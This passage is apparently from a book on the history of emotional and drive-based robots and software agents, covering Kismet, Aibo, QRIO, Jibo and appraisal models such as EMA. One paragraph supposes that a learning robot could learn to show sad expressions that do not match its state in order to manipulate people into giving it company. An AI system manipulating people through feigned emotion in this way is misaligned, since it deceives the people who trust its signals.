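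Breazeal suggests that movement makes the expressions easier to recognise, but the evidence is thin. The video test offered fewer labels and left out the stern face, one of the hardest to recognise. For the six expressions included in both tests, recognition averaged 74 per cent with still images and 79 per cent with video. Only seven people watched the videos, so the gap amounts to about two answers out of 42.

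Choosing from a list is also easier than working out what a robot's face means and how to respond while interacting with it. Testing whether people could do that required them to meet Kismet.

### Praising and scolding the robot

In the best-documented sessions, people influenced Kismet through their tone of voice. A program used the melody of their speech, not the words, to classify it as praise, prohibition, a call for attention or soothing. The program tended to confuse soothing with neutral speech, so Breazeal made Kismet treat speech as soothing only if the robot was already distressed. Her 2003 account mostly describes what people did and does not report how often the program classified their tone correctly.

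Five women aged 23 to 54 took part and spoke English, Russian, French, German or Indonesian. Four were new to Kismet and one knew it well. Breazeal asked them to express each of the four intentions and to signal when they thought they had conveyed it.

All five women relied on the robot's face and posture, repeating themselves with variations until the right expression appeared. When the wrong one appeared, they often exaggerated their tone. One woman scolded Kismet until it dipped its head, then continued in a lower and lower voice until it frowned. Sometimes a woman and the robot copied each other, both hanging their heads further each time. After successfully scolding Kismet, several of the women looked at the experimenter in anguish and said they felt "terrible" or "guilty".

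Breazeal had asked the women to judge when the robot had understood, which gave them a reason to watch its face closely, but nobody had asked them to feel guilty or to lower their own heads. In other sessions, people who waved a toy too close to Kismet usually backed off when it looked distressed. These reactions suggest that people adjusted their behaviour to the robot's expressions, often within a second or so, which was the central claim of the design.

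It is less clear how much the drives contributed to people's responses to Kismet. Tone of voice affected Kismet's emotions directly, so a robot with no social drive could have produced the same sad face after a scolding. Breazeal did not compare Kismet with a version that had its drives switched off, or with one that changed its expression at random. Such a comparison would have shown whether it mattered to people that the robot's expressions followed from its needs.

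### Sixty children meet Kismet and Cog

A study in which the robots often failed to work offers some indirect evidence on this. *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, by Sherry Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues, describes how 60 children met one or both robots in the summer of 2001. The paper gives the children's ages as 8 to 13, though several in the case descriptions are 5, 6 or 7. Cog, which Brian Scassellati had developed in the same laboratory as Kismet, was a humanoid upper body that could turn towards people and copy their arm movements. Turkle, a clinical psychologist and ethnographer at MIT, led the analysis with her assistant Olivia Dasté.

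Each child spent about 20 minutes with a robot, talked to a researcher afterwards, and then came back for a group session. The team called the work exploratory and did not run it as an experiment.

During the study Kismet sometimes had trouble hearing, speaking or following eye movements, and one of Cog's arms never worked. The children made excuses for the robots, deciding that Kismet was deaf, ill, shy, asleep, too young to understand, or speaking another language. When Kismet's microphone was broken, one six-year-old was sure that it was speaking Korean, although he knew no Korean. Many children, especially girls, treated Kismet as a baby, and sang to it, stroked it and played peek-a-boo. Others lost their temper. One 12-year-old boy told it to eat his pen and pushed the pen into its mouth, but he kept trying to make it talk.

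Some children took the faults personally. An eight-year-old whose older brothers beat him up concluded that Kismet had stopped talking to him because it liked his brothers better. Another eight-year-old boy kept asking Kismet to say "I love you" and looked close to tears when it stayed silent. A few minutes later it babbled something, and he decided, with obvious relief, that it had said the words.

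Scassellati thought it wrong for children to leave believing that Cog was a living creature. He showed 30 of them the computers that ran it and what its cameras saw, answered their questions, and let them control its movements. This made almost no difference. One nine-year-old, Blair, had said Cog was alive because it moved on its own. After moving it herself, she said it felt more alive than before.

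These children cared for a Kismet that could not hear them about as tenderly as one would expect them to care for a working one. That suggests that its eyes, ears and babbling, together with the children's own expectations, elicited much of the care that Breazeal had meant its drives and emotions to elicit. The researchers also report some evidence against this view. Children felt that a broken Kismet or Cog could still connect with them, but they don't feel this about a broken Furby or Aibo. However, the study had no comparison group, and a visit to a famous laboratory is a special occasion for a child.

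### The objections of Turkle and Suchman

Turkle calls such machines "relational artifacts", objects that appear to have states of mind that people can affect. Writing about the robot companion Paro in the London Review of Books (2006), she argued that these artifacts convince people they are in a relationship by pushing "Darwinian" buttons such as eye contact. An old woman felt that Paro understood her, but in Turkle's view it understood nothing. Turkle (2007) traces this "crisis of authenticity" back to ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned people's remarks into sympathetic questions, as a psychotherapist might.

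Breazeal would not dispute that Kismet triggers people's urge to nurture. In an earlier paper with Anne Foerst, which Turkle and colleagues quote, she wrote that an infant-like appearance could lead people to treat the robot as "a cute creature in need of protection and care". She told Techgnosis that she wanted to create "an infant-caregiver-like interaction". She and Turkle disagree over whether a designer should trigger this urge when there is nobody to benefit from the care. The two eight-year-old boys are the best evidence for Turkle's side, because a technical fault hurt them in a way that a broken toy car would not have.

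Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, objects instead that the usual way of presenting humanoid robots hides their developers and the practical work on which their abilities depend (Suchman, 2013). Using Kismet as one of three cases, Suchman (2011) contrasts such robots with laboratory animals. Scientists increasingly standardize their animals so that others can repeat the work, while a humanoid robot becomes an individual with a seemingly natural life of its own.

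Breazeal set Kismet's ratings for arousal, valence and stance by hand, found the thresholds by trial and error, and wrote each rule for recognising a significant event. Laboratory members were constantly working on the robots while the children visited. Discover's *The Robot That Loves People* shows little of this. It begins with a head on a workbench that "looks lonely" and scans the room for someone to sit with it.

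Visitors also helped to make the interactions succeed. Suchman (2016), in *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary*, discusses a video of passers-by who met Mertz, another sociable robot at MIT, and turned themselves into slightly cartoonish characters to suit it. The women who exaggerated their voices for Kismet did much the same. Breazeal sees this as a success, because Kismet was meant to adjust people's behaviour until both sides performed well. Suchman would say that the social ability belongs to the whole arrangement of robot, visitor and laboratory, and not to the robot. Both descriptions fit the sessions, but Suchman's is a better guide to what to expect elsewhere, because a robot that depends on cooperative visitors may do badly with people who are busy or bored.

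Suchman also argues, in the chapter *Demystifications and Reenchantments of the Humanlike Machine* (2006), that humanlike machines reveal their makers' assumptions about people. Kismet's emotions include the six that Ekman considered basic, although psychologists had not settled which emotions are basic, and the caretaker in Breazeal's 1998 paper is always "she".

Suchman's *Agencies in Technology Design* describes an artwork by Heidi Tikka as an alternative. The visitor sits with a cloth in her lap, and a projector shows a moving image of Tikka's baby son on it. The baby responds to how she holds him and disappears when she stands up. The work evokes the feeling of caring for an infant and keeps reminding the visitor that it is artificial. Scassellati's experience with Cog gives some reason to doubt that such reminders change much, at least for children. However, he explained the machine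 after the children had made friends with it, whereas Tikka built the reminder into the encounter.

### The learning that was meant to follow

Breazeal puts "emotion" in quotation marks when she writes about Kismet, to mark it as an analogy. She argues that robots that live among people will need social and emotional characteristics, so the question is which kind. She also defends treating a robot as a fully social being before it is one, a habit that worries her critics. Parents treat babies this way, and she believed that Kismet could develop socially only if people did the same with it.

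This argument works for babies because they grow into the abilities their parents credit them with. It applies to Kismet only if the robot learns something from the attention it gets. In 1998 Breazeal described a robot that "learns how to manipulate the caretaker into satisfying its internal drives", but she left the details to future papers.

Five years later she still listed learning from social exchanges as a next step for Kismet. In her 2003 table of emotions, joy would "eventually" reinforce behaviour and sorrow would eventually discourage it, so neither did yet. She also planned for Kismet to form its own idea of what people feel. It would copy a person's reaction to something unfamiliar, as infants do when they check a parent's face before touching a new object. But many of the children believed they had taught Kismet something. A nine-year-old girl thought it spoke better with each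 child who visited.

Kismet's face followed its internal state because Breazeal had wired the two together. The robot would have been considerably different if it could choose its own expression and received a reward whenever a drive moved closer to the desired level. If a sad face brought people over faster than a neutral one, the robot would learn to look sad whenever it needed company, and perhaps whenever it needed a toy. Nothing in such a rule would keep its expression matched to its internal state. The women who had scolded Kismet felt guilty, which suggests that a sad face would have worked very well. Breazeal never reported a Kismet that learned in this way, so the robot provides no evidence on whether a social drive stays harmless once a machine can learn how to satisfy it.

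Breazeal pursued some of the other plans with her next laboratory robot, Leonardo, a furry creature with large ears and an expressive face. Leonardo learned simple tasks, such as pressing buttons, from people who showed it what to do and talked it through the steps. It could also learn from a person's reaction whether to approach or avoid a new object. In both cases a person set out to teach the robot, rather than the robot working out for itself how to get what it needed from people. Breazeal later founded a company to sell Jibo, a social robot for the home.

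## Aibo and the robots sold as companions

While visitors were meeting Kismet at MIT, Sony began selling a robot with artificial drives. It had shown a small four-legged prototype in 1997, and in 1999 it launched Aibo, a robot dog for the home. In *Development of Entertainment Robot AIBO*, Sony engineers Fujita, Kageyama and colleagues (2003) explain why they chose entertainment. Household robots were not yet safe or reliable enough to do useful work, but a robot meant only to be good company did not have to be. A robot dog can sometimes ignore its owner and still be good company, while a vacuum cleaner that misses half the floor has failed at its job.

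Sony worked on the dog's behaviour with Ronald Arkin, whose group had built the praying mantis robot. They started from ethologists' catalogue of the full range of dog behaviour and turned it into 12 groups of behaviour with more than 140 modules, such as whining for attention and sniffing. They also recommended 22 motivational variables for eventual use, including guilt, jealousy and spite.

### Need and opportunity

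Sony later developed the scheme for its humanoid robot, first called SDR and then QRIO. The fullest account of the calculation is in *Behavior controlling system and behavior controlling method for robot* (2005), a Sony patent application that uses a two-legged robot as its example. Most of the robot's internal variables run from 0 to 100. Nourishment is the charge left in the battery, fatigue depends on steps walked or power used, pain depends on the strain on the joints, and sleepiness grows with how long the robot has been on.

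Each variable produces a need between −1 and 1 and a level of satisfaction. The need for nourishment is strongest when the battery is empty, reaches zero at a charge of about 80, and is negative above that, so the robot is reluctant to "eat". Satisfaction with nourishment rises until the charge is about 80 and then falls back to zero at 100, so too much is as bad as too little, as with Kismet's drives.

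The robot also stores what it can expect from the objects around it. In the application's example, eating the largest object of the best kind adds 30 to nourishment and the largest of the worst kind adds 10. Walking to a distant object adds up to 20 to fatigue. For objects of intermediate size or distance, the program interpolates. From these expectations it calculates how good an opportunity each behaviour offers, and then how strongly to favour the behaviour:

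opportunity = α × expected change in satisfaction + (1 − α) × expected satisfaction afterwards

activation = β × need + (1 − β) × opportunity

The designer sets α and β between 0 and 1. (The application prints the second formula as a product, but the explanation that β shifts the balance between need and opportunity makes sense only for a sum.) The robot carries out the behaviour with the highest activation, and can carry out a second one at the same time if the two use different parts of the body.

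The numbers in this table are invented. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the robot can either recharge or play with a ball at its feet. The need to play is always 0.3, current satisfaction with play is 0.6, and playing with the ball is expected to raise that satisfaction by 0.3, which gives playing an activation of 0.45.

| Situation | Need to recharge | Present satisfaction with charge | Expected change | Activation of recharging | Choice |
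|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery half full, charger out of sight | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.35 | Play |
| Battery half full, charger in view | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | Recharge |
| Battery nearly empty, charger out of sight | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.475 | Recharge |

In the first row the robot plays even though it needs to recharge more than it needs to play, because the ball is there and the charger is not. In the last row its need to recharge is enough on its own to make it look for the charger. Tyrrell's formula for plain drives also had both properties. The Sony scheme adds a forecast of how much good a particular object will do. These forecasts are much like the values that objects advertise in The Sims, but the robot keeps them in its own database, and the engineers allowed for it to correct them by learning.

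However, the formula wrongly credits a behaviour with satisfaction that the robot already has, because opportunity includes expected satisfaction as well as the change in it. In the example, half of the 0.6 for play counts towards the opportunity to play, though the robot would be just as satisfied if it left the ball alone. Setting α to 1 would remove this credit.

### Emotions computed from needs

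The robot's emotions come from the same variables. Arkin explains that pleasantness is high as long as variables such as hunger and thirst stay within their set limits. Arousal follows a daily rhythm and rises sharply when something unexpected happens, and confidence depends on how certain the robot is of what it has recognised. Each of the six emotions corresponds to a different region of the space defined by these three scales.

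In the patent application, an unpleasant and exciting event makes the robot angry if its confidence about what is happening is high, and afraid if that confidence is low. Kismet used stance to separate the two emotions.

Accounts differ on what the emotions did. Arkin describes them as affecting which behaviours the robot could choose. *Behavior selection and motion modulation in emotionally grounded architecture for QRIO SDR-4XII* (Sawada, Takagi and Fujita, 2004) uses homeostasis to choose the behaviour and emotion to alter how the robot moves, so emotion is mostly for the benefit of people watching. A happy robot and an unhappy one would both go to the charger, but the happy one might walk more briskly.

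### Whose needs come first

The patent application also deals with a problem that none of the earlier machines had to face. A pet that follows only its own needs is charming for a while, but it will go and lie down when its owner is in tears. Sony's engineers proposed that the robot keep a second set of variables for the person it is with, covering hunger, fatigue, mood and so on. It would estimate them from the person's face, gestures and tone of voice, or simply ask when they last ate. Each behaviour then has two activation levels, one for the robot's needs and one for the person's, and an "ego-parameter", *e*, weighs them against each other:

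activation = *e* × activation for the robot + (1 − *e*) × activation for the person

Suppose recharging scores 0.60 for the robot and 0 for the person, while playing with the ball scores 0.45 for the robot and 0.80 for a person who looks sad. With *e* at 0.9, recharging totals 0.54 and playing totals 0.485, so the robot recharges. With *e* at 0.5, recharging totals 0.30 and playing totals 0.625, so the robot plays with the ball to cheer the person up.

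The program raises *e* when the robot's own needs are pressing and lowers it when they are met or when the person seems very upset. The engineers did not want to fix it at zero, because the robot would then consider only people. It would not protect itself from damage and would have nothing to do in an empty room, and they thought it would come across as "merely a faithful slave".

This early engineered drive to look after people shows how much such drives depend on perception. The robot can measure its own battery level, but it has to estimate how somebody feels, so a misread face can make it dance for a person who wants to be left alone.

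### What the Aibo in the shops ran

Arkin and Sony's researchers tested only a small part of the dog model on an Aibo. They included three of the model's 12 groups of behaviour (investigating, eating and drinking, and play), with a total of eight basic actions. The robot walked around a walled square 120 centimetres across, where a red circle stood for food, a blue one for water and a green one for its master. Six needs rose with time and fell when the robot performed the matching action. If its hunger was high and no food was in sight, it investigated.

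The program had a fault that Tyrrell's voting network would have avoided. The program first chose a group of behaviours and only then an action within it. When the robot was very hungry and could see water, the program chose the group for eating and drinking, but neither action was suitable because the robot had no food to eat and no thirst to make it drink. The researchers thought that a better arrangement of the tree would prevent this.

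The commercial Aibo had a different and simpler set of needs. *Entertainment Robot AIBO*, by Fujita, Kageyama and colleagues, lists five instincts (sleep, curiosity, affection, battery charging and exercise) and the same six emotions as Velásquez's Cathexis. The drives were therefore part of the product and not just advertising, but in their 2003 article the engineers name them as only one of five ingredients. The other four were movements that animators mostly made by hand, behaviour modules that moved from one state to the next partly by chance, reinforcement learning that let owners shape the dog's choices, and software that replaced its modules over time so that the dog "grew up".

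Sony's publications don't make clear how often hunger or affection, rather than a random transition, decided what a customer's Aibo did, and Arkin notes that some details were proprietary. The engineers said openly that the combination was supposed to give owners the impression that Aibo had instincts and emotions and to encourage them to empathise with it. An unpredictable change of state may serve that purpose nearly as well as a drive, since an owner who sees the dog suddenly get up and wander off will usually think of a reason for it.

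Later Aibo models could recognise spoken words, but they did not answer in words. Sony had them reply with sounds that copied the pitch and loudness of the owner's voice, so that nobody would expect them to understand more than they did.

### Seven years on sale, and a second attempt

Aibo went on sale on 1 June 1999. According to Kids Web Japan's *Robotic Dog Expresses Joy, Sorrow* (1999), Sony offered 3,000 in Japan at 250,000 yen and 2,000 in the United States at $2,500. The Japanese batch sold out over the internet in 20 minutes. Sony later released cheaper models, including a $599 one that looked like a bulldog or pug (Sony, 2002).

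On 26 January 2006 Sony announced that it would end production of Aibo by March. *Sony to stop producing AIBO, the robot dog* (2006) reports that the company had sold more than 150,000 worldwide. Some later articles give the same number for Japan alone, probably by mistake. That total is about 22,000 a year, which is respectable for an expensive robot but tiny for a company of Sony's size. Creatures had sold four times as many copies in its first two years, though at the price of a computer game.

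Sony ended Aibo and QRIO for business reasons unrelated to drives or emotions. In a statement reproduced in Gizmodo's *Sony Confirms Robot Shutdown, QUALIA Axed?*, the company committed itself to electronics, games and entertainment, with an emphasis on profitability. It planned no new research for either robot but would continue work on component technologies such as visual recognition. Mail & Guardian's *Sobering Sony puts robodog to sleep* (2006) points out that the announcement came with a record profit for the quarter, so Sony was not desperate for cash that winter. It was restructuring after several difficult years, and a niche product was easy to cut. The decision left the work on QRIO's architecture without a robot two years after Sony had applied in Japan to patent the ego-parameter. Google Patents lists the American application as abandoned.

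Sony brought Aibo back when its profits recovered. Fortune (2017) reported that the new model would cost 198,000 yen, go on sale in Japan in January 2018 and use cloud computing to develop each dog's personality. DW noted that owners also had to pay for the online services. Sony sold 20,000 in Japan in the first six months, almost as many as it had sold of the old models worldwide in an average year. The American version, launched later in 2018, cost nearly $3,000. By mid-2026 Sony had decided to stop selling this model in Japan, according to Oman Observer's *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy 'aibo'*.

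### Jibo, Cozmo and Moxie

Smaller companies could not afford to wait for the market to improve. In 2014 Breazeal's company raised money from the public for Jibo, a talking tabletop robot with a swivelling body and a screen for a face. The company presented Jibo more as a witty member of the family than as a creature with needs. When it was delivered in late 2017, it cost about $900. By then Amazon and Google were selling speakers that answered questions and played music for a fraction of the price, and reviewers found that Jibo did less than the speakers. The company sold its assets in 2018. The following spring, Jibo robots told their owners that the servers they relied on would soon be switched off, and thanked the owners for having them around.

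Cozmo, a hand-sized toy robot, stayed closer to the older tradition. Anki, an American company, launched it in 2016 for about $180 and advertised its "emotion engine". In a later version of the app, Cozmo had three meters much like those in The Sims, which the owner kept up by feeding, repairing and playing with it. Anki closed in 2019 after a round of investment fell through. Embodied, which made a talking robot for children called Moxie, also cited a failed investment round when it announced its closure in December 2024.

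These failures are weak evidence about drives, because investors stopped funding both Jibo, which used them little, and Cozmo, which used them a good deal. Building a robot costs far more than writing a game, and the companies had to keep running servers for customers who had already paid. An original Aibo stored its whole personality on board and could keep working without Sony for as long as somebody could find spare parts. Jibo and Moxie lost most of their abilities when their servers shut down.

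Moxie used a language model running in the cloud to hold conversations that no team of writers could have scripted. But a language model does not replace a drive to seek company, because it produces a reply only when other software sends it input. A designer still has to decide when a robot in a quiet room should go and find somebody, and can use a timer, a variable that rises like Kismet's social drive, or regular prompts for the model to choose the next action.

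Some Japanese companies have made companion robots that don't speak. Groove X's Lovot, which reached its first customers in 2019, is a warm, wheeled robot that approaches people to be held. Casio's Moflin, launched in 2024, is a furry robot about the size of a guinea pig, and the company describes it as having feelings that depend on how its owner treats it. Both are closer to Aibo's original design than to Jibo's. Their lack of speech also keeps expectations low, as Aibo's wordless replies did.

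### What attachment to Aibo can prove

Many owners loved their Aibos. When Sony ended production, the Los Angeles Times (2006) described owners as fiercely loyal and worried about spare parts. Fortune (2018) mentioned owners in Japan who bought parts on eBay and held funerals for Aibos that nobody could repair. Fujita (2004), in *On activating human communications with pet-type robot AIBO*, used Sony's marketing data and experiments to argue that Aibo stirred people's emotions and helped them communicate with each other.

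People who hold funerals for a robot are not typical customers, though, and Fujita worked for its manufacturer. Tanaka and Oka (2006), in *Improvement in human-robot relation through lifelike learning ability*, started from the opposite observation, that people soon tire of pet robots. They blamed a lack of lifelike learning and enabled Aibo to learn to sit or shake hands through training, as a dog does. Both observations can be true, because owners who got bored put their Aibo away and journalists later interviewed those who had kept theirs out.

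As with the norns, people's attachment to Aibo may have come more from its appearance than from its drives. It had a puppy's proportions, carefully animated movements and eyes that lit up green when it was happy and red when it was angry. Japanese psychologists gave 53 pairs of five- and six-year-olds five minutes with either Aibo or a robot dog that spoke in human words. The children played with the two robots differently but gave similar answers to questions about them. Half said the robot dogs were alive, and on some questions more than 90 per cent credited them with mental states. Because the answers were similar for two such different robots, the details of Aibo's instincts probably had little effect on them, at least after only five minutes of play.

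Drives would be more likely to matter over months, when an owner has seen every trick and the only interest left is in what the dog will do next and why. Longer studies exist for other robots. In *Effects of Robot-Assisted Activity for Elderly People and Nurses*, Wada, Shibata and colleagues (2004) brought robot seals to a day centre and asked elderly visitors to pick the drawn face that matched their mood. They reported that mood improved after time with the seals. The seal has internal rhythms, such as a daily need for sleep, but the researchers wanted to know whether the seals helped, so they did not need to separate the effects of the fur from those of the program.

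## Software agents whose emotions came from judging events

From the late 1980s, researchers modelled emotions using psychologists' appraisal theories, which derive emotions from judgements about events. They did this mostly in software agents without bodies. Disappointment, for example, requires an event that ends a hope, whereas Aibo's need to recharge grew whether or not anything happened around it.

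### Rules for 22 emotions

Most of these agents began with *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*, which Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published in 1988. The theory, usually called OCC after their initials, sorts 22 emotions by what they are about. Joy and pity concern events, pride and admiration concern people's actions, and love and hate concern objects, including people. Some emotions are compounds, such as gratitude, which combines approval of what somebody did with pleasure at the result. In *There and Back Again* (2022), a chapter of the book's second edition, the computer scientists Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella credit the theory's detailed rules with giving programmers a clear path to modelling emotion.

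The rules for uncertain events are among the easiest to program. The prospect of a desirable event causes hope, and the prospect of an undesirable one causes fear. If the event then fails to happen, hope turns into disappointment and fear into relief. OCC names the factors that strengthen each emotion but leaves most of the arithmetic open. Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer, in *A Formal Model of Emotions*, explain that each emotion has a potential, which depends on those factors, and a threshold. The intensity is the potential minus the threshold, or zero if the threshold is higher. Many programmers calculated the potential by multiplication, so that for hope and fear:

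intensity = size of desirability × likelihood − threshold

Suppose a character is waiting to hear about a job and also worries about losing its flat. Both thresholds are 1, a number invented for this example.

| Prospect | Desirability | Likelihood | While waiting | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the job | 10 | 0.7 | Hope: 7 − 1 = 6 | Satisfaction | Disappointment: 6 |
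| Losing the flat | −8 | 0.4 | Fear: 3.2 − 1 = 2.2 | Fears confirmed | Relief: 2.2 |

In this simple version, disappointment is as strong as the hope before it, and relief is as strong as the fear. Mood affects emotions by changing their thresholds. If a good mood raises the threshold for fear to 3, the fear drops to 0.2 and the character hardly worries about its flat.

*Reactions to Events* (2022), another chapter of the second edition, discusses a traveller who misses a plane and later learns that it crashed. The program's calculation wrongly gives her no relief, because she never feared the crash. To produce relief, the program would have to work out what would have happened if she had caught the plane, which is much harder than multiplying two numbers.

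### EMA and the pigeon

Gratch and Marsella developed their own program, EMA, at the University of Southern California and named it after *Emotion and Adaptation*, a book by the psychologist Richard Lazarus. They tested EMA against people's reports more thoroughly than most such models have been.

EMA keeps a record of what the agent believes has happened, what is true now and what may happen next, including its own plans and other people's. Facts that matter to the agent have a value, and future ones also have a probability. For each such fact, the program works out whether it is desirable, likely and expected, who caused it, whether the agent can control it, and whether it might change without the agent's intervention. A short list of rules translates these main appraisal variables into emotions.

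| Judgement | Emotion |
|---|---|
| Unexpected | Surprise |
| Desirable but uncertain | Hope |
| Desirable and certain | Joy |
| Undesirable but uncertain | Fear |
| Undesirable and certain | Sadness |
| Undesirable, somebody else's doing, and at least partly controllable | Anger |
| Bad for somebody else, and the agent's own doing | Guilt |

Many of these emotions can be active at once. EMA adds up the emotions of each type to form a mood, which strengthens further emotions of the same type. The strongest emotion attached to the facts the agent is currently dealing with determines its response.

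To show how this works over time, Marsella and Gratch (2009), in *EMA*, modelled an accident in their own laboratory. They were filming two actors when a pigeon flew in through the window. Within 2.6 seconds, an actor who was holding an umbrella and playing a sergeant looked surprised, then frightened, prepared to hit the bird, lowered the umbrella and moved to help. In the model, the sequence runs as follows:

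1. An unexpected sound causes surprise, so the agent turns to look and sees a bird approaching.
2. It infers that the bird may attack. Injury is undesirable and uncertain, and the bird is too close to hit, so the agent has little control. It feels fear and backs away.
3. Backing away leaves enough room to swing the umbrella. The agent now has some control, so its fear becomes anger and it starts to raise the umbrella.
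4. The bird gets caught in the other actor's hair. The chance of an attack drops to zero, the bird's injury becomes the main concern, and the agent goes to help it.

At the last step, EMA produced anger, but the actor seemed to feel compassion. Marsella and Gratch attributed the mismatch to EMA's lack of rules for emotions felt on someone else's behalf.

The modellers used the example to argue that appraisal itself is always quick and automatic. Other psychologists had proposed separate fast and slow kinds of appraisal, or a fixed order in which a person checks an event for relevance, consequences, control and moral significance. In EMA, the emotion changes because the situation changes or because the agent works out something new about it. This explanation is simpler, but the video can't establish that it is correct, because the modellers chose the agent's knowledge and set the delays after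 watching it. They also acknowledged that the rival theories could fit the same sequence if suitably adjusted.

### Coping by changing the world or one's mind

EMA has 12 coping strategies. Some change the situation, such as making a plan, asking for help or making amends. Others change what the agent believes or wants, such as blaming somebody else or finding a silver lining. The agent generally acts when it has control over the situation, and adjusts its beliefs or desires when it has little.

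Suppose a player values winning a game at 20 but thinks she has only a 30 per cent chance. Her hope is 20 × 0.3 = 6 and her fear is 20 × 0.7 = 14, so she copes with the fear because it is stronger. If she can do little about the game, she may persuade herself that her chances are better (wishful thinking), stop trying to win (resignation) or decide that winning matters less (distancing). If distancing lowers the value of winning by a quarter, to 15, her fear falls to 10.5, although her position in the game is no better.

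In standard decision theory, the value of a prize doesn't depend on the chance of getting it. EMA breaks this rule by design because people seem to do the same. Distancing would be a fault in a machine meant to pursue a goal reliably. It resembles Kismet's sleep, which relieved the robot's loneliness without any company, except that an EMA agent lowers the importance of the goal itself.

### Testing EMA against people

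*Evaluating a Computational Model of Emotion*, an early test of EMA, compared the model with people's answers to a standard clinical questionnaire about emotion and coping, which asked them to imagine a stressful situation that developed slowly. Marsella and Gratch then revised the model so that anger also depended on control. But imagining a loss differs from suffering one, and people may answer such questions from their beliefs about emotion rather than from what they would feel.

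Gratch, Marsella, Wang and colleagues (2009) ran a more realistic test in *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion*. People played the board game Battleship for up to $10 against an opponent who worked for the researchers. The opponent watched the player's board through a hidden camera, so the researchers could decide who won. Before, during and after the game, players rated their emotions, their chances of winning and how much winning mattered to them, all from 0 to 100. The analysis covered 101 players.

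The researchers then compared formulas from different emotion programs. The table shows the share of the variation in reported emotion that two of the formulas explained.

| Formula | Joy | Sadness | Hope | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply value and probability | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Add value and probability | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Multiplication, which EMA uses for hope and fear, clearly did better for those two emotions. A formula based on how much the probability had just changed did worse than simply predicting the average, although it has succeeded in experiments with single gambles. In a long game, the change could be measured from the start, the last ship sunk or the last move, and it is unclear which to use.

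These figures somewhat overstate the formulas' accuracy. They are averages for four groups of players at five stages of the game, so they don't show how well the formulas would predict one player's feelings, and the researchers adjusted several numbers in each formula to fit the data. The results for joy also didn't quite fit EMA, which produces joy only when a goal is certain. The best-fitting curve rose throughout the game, though more steeply towards the end. The researchers suggested that players enjoyed sinking individual ships, and that EMA would produce the same pattern if its designer listed each ship as a separate goal. That is plausible, but it means EMA's predictions depend on how the designer describes the game.

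The same games tested EMA's predictions about coping. Losing players came to care less about winning, as expected if they were distancing themselves, and there was weaker evidence that they also tried less. EMA had predicted that people would use wishful thinking to relieve bad feelings, but the losing players who had most wanted to win were if anything less optimistic than the other losing players. Wishful thinking appeared instead among winning players, who had the least need of it. The more they had wanted to win, the more optimistic they were (a correlation of 0.46).

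*The Appraisal Equivalence Hypothesis* (Gratch, Cheng and Marsella, 2015) tested a broader claim, that two situations produce the same emotions if people judge them the same way. The researchers rigged two games so that each player took the lead and then fell back to level. The games were Battleship, with 49 players, and a computer game in which 78 players clicked rapidly to improve their chances of moving a mouse towards a goal. In both games, hope and joy rose when players got ahead and fell when they were level again. Hope rose by 10 points and then fell by 16 in Battleship, and rose by 8 and then fell by about 9 in the mouse game. Neither emotion differed significantly between the start and the return to level.

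Players didn't judge the two moments in the same way, although that last result looks like a success for EMA. In the mouse game, they put their chances of winning at 67 per cent at the start and 61 per cent when they were level again, while the importance of winning rose from 63 to 69. Multiplying these averages gives 42 both times, which fits the nearly unchanged hope. In Battleship, the same calculation gives a rise from 37 to 42, yet reported hope fell slightly. Overall, the evidence supports the idea that hope and fear depend on value and probability. Most of EMA's other variables, such as blame and control, played little part in these games.

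### Characters for stories and schools

Other designers used appraisal to create convincing characters. Joseph Bates's Oz project at Carnegie Mellon University, which began around 1990, borrowed from animators the idea that a character can be believable without being realistic. Its emotion system, Scott Neal Reilly's Em, adapted OCC, and Neal Reilly did not claim that its formulas matched human feelings. FAtiMA, by João Dias, Ana Paiva and colleagues in Lisbon, combined quick emotional reactions with hopes and fears about the character's plans. It controlled the characters in FearNot!, a program in which children watched a pupil being bullied and advised the victim on what to do. In a controlled trial in British and German primary schools, bullied children who used FearNot! were more likely than those who did not to have escaped bullying soon afterwards. The trial tested the whole program,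 so it could not show whether the calculated emotions helped, and the benefit could have come from the stories or from practice in giving advice.

### Sloman's disturbed attention

EMA produces fear by applying a rule. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and computer scientist at Sussex and later Birmingham, thought some emotions need no rule of their own. He and Monica Croucher argued in *Why Robots Will Have Emotions* (1981) that these emotions would arise in any sufficiently complex mind with many motives and limited time to think.

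Sloman built on Simon's theory of interrupts. In his account, a filter protects the mind's limited attention by admitting only new motives that are insistent enough. The filter has to work quickly, so it can't examine whether a motive deserves attention. Suppose the filter's threshold is 0.6 and the thought of a friend who has just died has an insistence of 0.8. The person decides to finish some work and grieve later, but the decision doesn't lower the insistence, so the thought keeps returning. Sloman called this loss of control a perturbance and regarded it as central to states such as grief, infatuation and humiliation.

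His later work divided the mind into three layers. The oldest reacts automatically, as when a noise startles an animal. The second considers possible futures, which makes apprehension possible. The third monitors and directs the agent's own thinking. Only an agent with this third layer can lose control of its attention, because a simpler agent never had that control. This answers the objection that any overloaded computer would count as emotional.

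Ian Wright and Sloman built a partial version called MINDER1, in which a simulated nursemaid looked after robot babies that could run out of power or fall into ditches. When several babies needed help at once, new alarms could keep interrupting the nursemaid's plans. MINDER1 showed that a program could produce a simple form of such disturbance without a variable called "distress", but nobody tested it against human reports as Gratch and Marsella did with EMA. If Sloman is right, a designer who wanted to remove these emotions would have to change how the agent filters its motives, because leaving out an emotion module wouldn't remove them. But a stricter filter might also block alarms about a real emergency.

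### Psi and MicroPsi

Dietrich Dörner, a psychologist at the University of Bamberg, gave bodily needs a larger role in his Psi theory, which he developed during the 1990s. The theory describes a complete agent whose needs affect both what it does and how it thinks. In his best-known simulation, a robot explores an island where it must find energy and water and avoid damage. It also needs certainty (the ability to predict what will happen) and competence (the ability to get things done). The full theory adds a need for contact with others.

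Each need produces a motive, whose strength depends on how great the need is and how likely the agent thinks it is to succeed. Settings called modulators then control the agent's thinking. Activation determines how quickly and forcefully it acts, resolution determines how much detail it considers, and the selection threshold determines how much stronger another motive must be to replace the current one. If the agent is looking for water with a motive strength of 0.5 and the threshold is 0.2, the motive to find food must exceed 0.7 to take over. This prevents the dithering between food and water that Tyrrell saw in his simulated animal.

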